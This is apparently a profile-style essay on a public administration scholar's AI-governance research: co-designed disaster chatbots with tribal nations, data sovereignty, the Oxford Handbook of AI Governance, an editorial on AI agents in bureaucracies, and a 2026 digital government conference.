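Their framework has three levels. The laws and policies that govern relations between FEMA and the tribes are the hardest to change, because both governments must agree. The partners set rules for the software within those laws, and designers make technical decisions within those rules. The technical decisions are the easiest to change. The people who set the rules then receive the results and can revise the rules.

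For the rules about software, the authors draw on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom. The partners have to settle:

- who may take part, for example whether a designer must be a member of the tribe
- what positions exist, such as co-designer or user
- what each position may decide
- what information each position may see
- who pays and who benefits

For instance, a tribal council might have the right to see the full history of a chatbot's development before adopting it for the whole tribe.

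This is a sensible list of things to settle before anyone writes code. But Chen and colleagues have not yet tested the framework, and they define accountability as the achievement of policy objectives, which leaves out much of what people usually mean by the word. Under that definition, a chatbot that helped most families get aid could count as accountable even if the other families had no way to find out why it hadn't helped them.

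The framework also has FEMA's tribal affairs staff take part in the design. Tribes may not want FEMA's help with the design, even if they want the agency to accept their reports. *Tribal Knowledge Cocreation in Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites Wang's 2023 dissertation, which found that tribal members preferred to lead the design of such systems and keep federal involvement to a minimum.

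Many tribes would probably have to write their software rules from scratch. According to the University of Oklahoma's *Tribal Nations AI Governance* (2025), no tribal nation was known to have passed laws on the risks of AI. A few weeks earlier, however, the Cherokee Nation had signed a policy that lists approved uses and requires quality reviews to protect its language and culture, according to the university's *AI in a Tribal Context* (2025).

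### Trying out chatbots with tribal members

The team's work on chatbots began before the grant. Tsai, Rayi and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Design Disaster Management Chatbot with Indigenous Communities*, presented a chatbot called Emergency Reporter. The 2024 paper on co-design, an expanded version of the 2023 paper, describes interviews with four emergency managers, two of whom held official tribal posts, and a workshop with 28 people, including leaders from the Omaha Tribe and the Sac and Fox Nation. Workshop participants tried reporting flood damage through the chatbot. In a second workshop, held on Omaha land, 14 people discussed drones with the researchers.

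Tsai and colleagues report substantial support for both technologies. The emergency managers liked that residents could send text and photographs instead of overwhelming the office with calls. But the designers ran the workshop, which may have encouraged favorable responses, and participants were not dealing with a flood at the time.

In *Utilizing Large Language Models in Tribal Emergency Management*, Gupta, Chen and Tsai (2024) tested an existing chatbot, the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-3.5. In October 2023 the team set up laptops in a community centre on the Omaha Reservation and asked 18 people to try it. Participants typed questions, read the answers and said aloud what they were thinking, in sessions of 10 to 30 minutes. The tribal council had endorsed the study, and the researchers relied on the tribe to refer participants.

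People generally found ChatGPT easy to use, though only a few had tried it before. They all wanted answers more specific to their community. The replies were too long for someone in an emergency, and the model's information stopped in September 2021, so it had no current weather data. The chief of tribal operations asked how any of this would reach people in remote areas.

One participant, an attorney general, typed 16 of the 47 prompts listed in the paper. She deliberately misspelled words to imitate someone in a crisis, and typed that her husband was having a heart attack. She also asked how someone who could not speak would call for help, and suggested that a chatbot could contact emergency services for them. A doctoral student noticed that an answer about FEMA left out the controversies over the agency, and said of another reply, "I don't think it's really helping out the tribal people."

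Gupta and colleagues conclude that their study supports the adoption of such chatbots, which goes further than their evidence. They recorded reactions to the advice but did not test whether it was correct or whether anyone could act on it. Most participants held official or professional posts, among them a judge, an emergency manager and two public safety directors, so they may not have had the same difficulties as a resident without internet access. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one tribe and that there was an imbalance of power between them and the participants.

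Current chatbots can search the web for recent information, which makes some of the complaints easier to address. But a search does not work when the network is down, and it cannot find knowledge that a tribe has never published.

Wang, Chen and colleagues studied that second problem in December 2023 by asking ten members of several tribes to review a chatbot's answers about their own nations. A Muscogee member said the chatbot mentioned the stomp dance but not its origin in keeping an everlasting fire, which is central to their religion. The answer about the Cheyenne and Arapaho left out the Washita Massacre. Another answer called the Sicangu "Brule Sioux", a name outsiders gave them and they find disrespectful.

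The interviewees suggested tribal elders, books by tribal authors, and tribal governments as sources of more information for the system. But a Kickapoo member said that some ceremonies are only for members of the tribe, so a more complete answer is not always better. Somebody has to decide what information the system may be given, and many tribes regard that decision as theirs, a principle called data sovereignty. Brookings' *Avoiding the next digital divide* (2026) also lists unauthorised use of sensitive cultural information among the concerns that AI raises for tribes.

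The team tried to respect this in its later prototypes. According to *Indigenous AI*, a project page, the researchers first loaded documents from the Sac and Fox into a tool that answers questions about uploaded files. They then built TribalLLM, which lets users report flood damage and draws on a local database with information from several tribes. Such a system looks up relevant passages and gives them to the language model along with the user's question. A tribe that controls the database can remove a document from it, but a document is much harder to remove from a model that a company has trained on it.

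Bano, Tsai and colleagues (2025) describe another prototype in *Exploring Responsible Use of Generative AI in Disaster Resilience for Indigenous Communities*. It assesses damage from users' photographs and prepares reports that include the community's in-kind contributions. The researchers discussed it with emergency professionals from various tribes at a 2024 conference of the National Congress of American Indians.

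The grant's scheduled end had passed by late 2026. The publications described here cover interviews, workshops, prototypes and an untested framework, but none describes a tribe using a chatbot in a real disaster.

### What each method can show

A survey of a representative sample can estimate how common an opinion is. Eighteen people recruited by referral cannot show how many members of the Omaha Tribe would use a chatbot in a flood. But survey respondents can only answer the questions they are asked, and few researchers would think to ask whether a system should call an ambulance for someone who cannot speak, or whether it uses an insulting name for the respondent's nation. The team learned about these concerns by watching people use a chatbot and asking them what was wrong with it.

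In the University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Elevating Indigenous Voices in AI* (2024), Chen says that tribal nations became more invested once the team began designing with them. That is plausible, and a good reason to work this way. It also makes the participants less suitable judges of the result, since people tend to think well of something they helped to make. The university says that surveys and feedback from the communities have validated the approach, but it mentions no comparison with tribes that received a finished chatbot without helping to design it.

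Neither method has yet shown that any of these systems works. Researchers could test the emergency chatbot by comparing damage reports made through it with reports made by telephone, recording how long each took, how many were complete, and how much of the damage FEMA accepted. Disasters are unpredictable, so a first test might have to be a drill, preferably with the internet switched off for part of it.

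## The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, journals and scholarly societies

In his work on AI, Chen has also spent much of his time editing other people's research and organising conferences. His largest editing project is *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which he edited with six colleagues for Oxford University Press. It has 49 chapters and 1,096 pages.

### The Handbook and its editors

In *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Bullock, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask how AI changes governance and how governance changes AI. A chapter on how the US Social Security Administration uses AI in deciding cases addresses the first question, and a chapter by the lawyer Brian Higgins on the legal elements of a permit programme for AI addresses the second.

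Three of the seven editors work in public administration: Chen, Justin Bullock of the University of Washington, and Matthew Young of Leiden University. Johannes Himmelreich, at Syracuse University, combines public administration with philosophy, and his colleague Baobao Zhang is a political scientist. Valerie Hudson studies international affairs at Texas A&M University, and Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia. Bullock and colleagues divided the sections among themselves as follows:

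| Section | Editors | Chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and overview | Bullock | 5 |
| Value foundations | Himmelreich | 7 |
| Developing a regulatory system | Hudson | 6 |
| Frameworks and approaches | Chen and Young | 4 |
| Assessment and implementation | Young and Chen | 5 |
| Views from the public, affected communities and technology workers | Zhang | 5 |
| Economics | Korinek | 5 |
| Domestic policy | Himmelreich | 5 |
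| International politics | Bullock | 7 |

Some contributors worked for the organisations they wrote about, or for companies that AI rules would affect. Kurt Glaze, a co-author of the Social Security chapter, worked for the Social Security Administration. Allan Dafoe of DeepMind wrote the opening overview of AI governance, and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote a chapter in the section on regulation. Their jobs gave them knowledge that outsiders lack, but also a stake in the rules.

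### Chen's part of the book

Chen and Young edited two sections, which together have nine chapters. Chen co-wrote the book's general introduction with the other six editors and one of the nine chapters with Michael Ahn. That chapter, *Governing AI Systems for Public Values* (Chen and Ahn, 2022), offers design principles and a process for governing AI. It appeared online a year before Chen and Ahn published their review and survey on the same subject with Wang.

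The other eight chapters cover, among other things, transparency, audits, rating systems meant to reduce bias, and the use of AI at each stage of policymaking. Two of them suggest different ways for an agency to decide whether to use an AI system.

Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, of the University of Pennsylvania, begin by noting that human officials make mistakes, both alone and in groups. They argue that an agency should compare an AI system with the people now doing the job, and ask whether the conditions for successful automation exist and whether the results would be better. This is a fair standard, since nobody expects the staff to be perfect either. But an agency must know how often its staff are wrong to apply it, and many agencies probably do not.

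Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology draws on system safety, the engineering study of accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and other systems that depend partly on software. He argues that working on the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because harm also depends on how people use it and on the institutions around it. An accurate fraud score can still ruin a family if an office stops payments automatically and takes three months to answer an appeal. The safety analysis therefore has to cover the office as well as the software.

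The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Suppose a program makes fewer mistakes than the staff on average but usually rejects people who have changed their names. An agency that compared only the averages would adopt it. An analysis like Dobbe's would be more likely to reveal the problem, because it starts with the ways the system could hurt someone.

These are the contributors' arguments, and Chen did not necessarily agree with them because he edited them.

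### Reviews, and how well the book has aged

The publisher quotes two reviews. Kevin Macnish, in *Computer Law & Security Review*, called the book "a fair starting point" for understanding how different disciplines see the problem, and recommended it to undergraduates and newcomers. He found many of the chapters clear and well written. Thomas Schürmann of Delphi Nexus Stack called it a "must-read". Publishers tend to quote favorable lines, so Macnish's modest praise is probably more informative. *AI governance* (Pay, 2025) is a three-page review of the book in *AI & Society*.

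Chen and Ahn's chapter went online on 14 February 2022, before the book was printed and nine months before ChatGPT was released. None of the book's 49 chapter titles mentions generative AI, language models or AI agents. Oxford has since published a separate volume on some of these topics, *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI* (Hacker, Engel and colleagues, 2026). In their introduction, Hacker and colleagues survey current rules, including the European Union's AI Act.

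The handbook's chapters on fairness, accountability and power should need the least updating, because someone whose claim is refused deserves a reason, whatever software was used. Chapters on law are more likely to be out of date. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so readers should check Charlotte Stix's chapter on EU policy against the final text.

In his chapter, Toby Shevlane described "structured access", in which a developer lets people use a model through a controlled service without giving them a copy. The leading American companies now sell their strongest models this way. This creates a problem for the subjects in Chen's sections, because agencies that rent such models, and their auditors, usually cannot inspect them.

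### AI agents as bureaucrats

Chen took up one of the missing subjects in *The brave new world of AI*, a five-page editorial in the *Asia Pacific Journal of Public Administration* (Bullock and Chen, 2024). The two complain that very little research on AI in public administration is about the future. The effects found so far are mixed, with AI improving efficiency, effectiveness and equity in some areas and worsening them in others. Bullock and Chen conclude that governments should treat AI neither as a cure-all nor as a plague. They expect it to keep improving as developers use more data and computing power. Because private companies lead that work, the two want public bodies to plan ahead for new systems.

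They then consider agents, organisations and governance.

They use "agents" to mean AI systems that can hold a role in an organisation and complete complex tasks on request. They expect these systems to become "artificial bureaucrats", a term Bullock had used since 2020. An agency would have to decide which jobs to give them, who directs them, where they fit in the hierarchy and what motivations they should have.

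The question about motivations is harder than it looks because a manager can influence a human clerk through pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal, but none of these works the same way on software. An agency that rents a model can add its own instructions, but it starts with whatever the developer trained into the model. Part of the answer may therefore depend on a company that the agency does not control.

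Bullock and Chen argue that agencies will need new designs for sharing information and new management structures to hold agents accountable. They do not say what holding an agent accountable would involve. A person will probably have to answer for what an agent does, and that person needs enough time and authority to stop it.

They see three long-term problems for governance:

- digital divides, which they find between governments and citizens, between rich and poor governments, between dominant and marginalised groups, and between public bodies and large technology companies
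- democratic accountability, because citizens lack the resources to challenge decisions based on AI, and human officials are badly placed to audit it
- dependence, because officials may defer more and more to AI agents as the agents become more capable

Dependence could develop without anyone choosing it. Suppose an official signs fifty permits a day that an AI agent has drafted. The first thousand are correct, so she stops reading them closely, and the agency stops hiring people who can draft permits themselves. When the agent makes a serious mistake, she is still signing every permit, but she is out of the habit of checking them and her colleagues no longer know how.

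Bullock and Chen want governance that strengthens officials' independent judgement and provides ethical frameworks for agents, but they do not describe either. They end with ten research questions, which is reasonable for a short editorial. An agency could start on the problem of deference before that research is done by slipping permits with deliberate errors into the queue and counting how many its officials catch.

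Bullock and Chen say that public organisations must use AI agents more to remain effective, but this would produce the dependence they worry about. Some deference is sensible if the agent is usually right, but it is difficult to keep enough people who can tell when it is wrong, especially if automation was supposed to save the work of checking.

### Chen's statements on risk and regulation

The editorial seems to be Chen's fullest statement on advanced AI. He wrote it with Bullock, whose research emphasises AI safety and human control, so it is unclear which of its concerns are mainly Chen's. The section on digital divides is close to his own work on access to supercomputers.

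The 2021 review calls for research on regulation beyond voluntary standards but does not specify which rules Chen would favour. He does not appear to have said publicly which AI laws he supports, or whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Journals, the society and local government

Chen is an associate editor of *Government Information Quarterly* and *Digital Government: Research and Practice*, according to the Digital Government Society's *Officers*. Associate editors usually find reviewers for a submission and recommend whether to publish it, while the chief editors make the final decision. He therefore has some say over which studies appear and what their authors must fix first. For example, he could ask authors to name the kind of AI they studied and publish their data, as his 2021 review recommended. That review was among the ten most downloaded articles in *Government Information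 Quarterly*, according to the University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Events & News*.

He is also president of the Digital Government Society, an international body of scholars and practitioners. He joined its board in 2018 and chaired the committee for its doctoral colloquium, where students discuss their dissertations with senior researchers. In June 2024 he co-chaired the society's conference in Taipei, where he and five others launched a chapter of the society on AI and government. Fadi Salem, his co-author on the 2021 review, chairs the chapter.

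The Digital Government Society says that the chapter will promote research on AI in government and on the governance of AI, and connect researchers with practitioners. The chapter plans talks, webinars and shared datasets, and admits people from industry and international organisations as well as academics. It has no power over governments or AI companies, but it can help researchers find one another and agree on what to study, which is useful in a field whose studies have been hard to compare.

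As a fellow of the National Academy of Public Administration, Chen can serve on panels that advise public agencies. He is also the citizen member of the oversight committee for the Douglas-Omaha Technology Commission, which provides technology for the city of Omaha and Douglas County. The university dates this post from 2024 to 2026 but also lists it under 2023.

Since the 2000s, Chen has studied services that neighbouring governments run together, and the commission is a small example. His seat gives him a say in how one city and one county manage their technology. That may include AI, but most of the commission's work is likely to be more ordinary, such as networks, security and replacing old software.

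### The 2026 conference in Omaha

Chen was lead chair of the society's 27th annual conference, held at the University of Nebraska at Omaha from 1 to 4 June 2026. His colleague Jooho Lee was lead programme chair. The theme was "Collaborative Digital Transformation for Public Value Creation", which combines two of Chen's long-standing interests, collaboration and public values.

Six of the 26 tracks in the Digital Government Society's *Call for Papers / Proposals* had AI in their titles. Chen co-chaired the track on generative AI in government with Salem, Theresa Pardo and Gianluca Misuraca, his fellow founders of the AI chapter. The other two founders, Sehl Mellouli and Adegboyega Ojo, co-chaired a track on developing AI for the public sector. So within two years of starting the chapter, all six founders were helping to decide which AI papers the conference would accept. Chen also co-chaired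 a track on digital infrastructure for science with Richard Knepper, his partner in the supercomputing research.

According to the call, longer versions of selected papers might be invited for submission to four journals, including both of those where Chen is an associate editor. This route may give a fairly small group of people a large influence over the field. But an invitation does not guarantee publication, since most of the papers invited for Chen's own special issue were not included.

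AI was even more prominent in the panels than in the tracks. The Digital Government Society's *Draft Detailed Program (as of May 20)* lists fifteen panels apart from the keynotes, ten of them with AI in their titles. Two were about a survey of AI in local government, one covering adoption and governance and the other covering personnel management, chief AI officers and trust in the American Midwest, Texas and South Korea. Others dealt with crisis management, public data, cities, and AI's threats to public values. The program also lists a workshop on AI governance from the perspective of the global South and a demonstration of how to assess whether a local government is ready for generative AI.

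The papers were more varied. Of the 94 in the draft programme, 23 were in the AI tracks, though others may also have dealt with AI. Eight of the 23 were on generative AI, which was almost absent from the research Chen reviewed in 2021.

M. Jae Moon of Yonsei University in South Korea was due to give a keynote on AI-driven government, and Pardo was due to give one on a plan for using AI to transform research universities, according to the Digital Government Society's *27th Annual International Conference on Digital Government Research*. Another keynote session brought together the chief information officers of Nebraska and three local governments or groups of governments. One of them, Derek Kruse, runs the technology commission that Chen's committee oversees.

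Edouardo Zendejas, who works with Chen on the tribal project, was to speak at the opening reception, and there was a panel on using AI to help tribal governments with disaster declarations. But the draft lists no paper session for the track on designing AI systems together with communities, the method the project uses. That track's papers may have moved to other tracks, or too few researchers may have had finished work of that kind to present.
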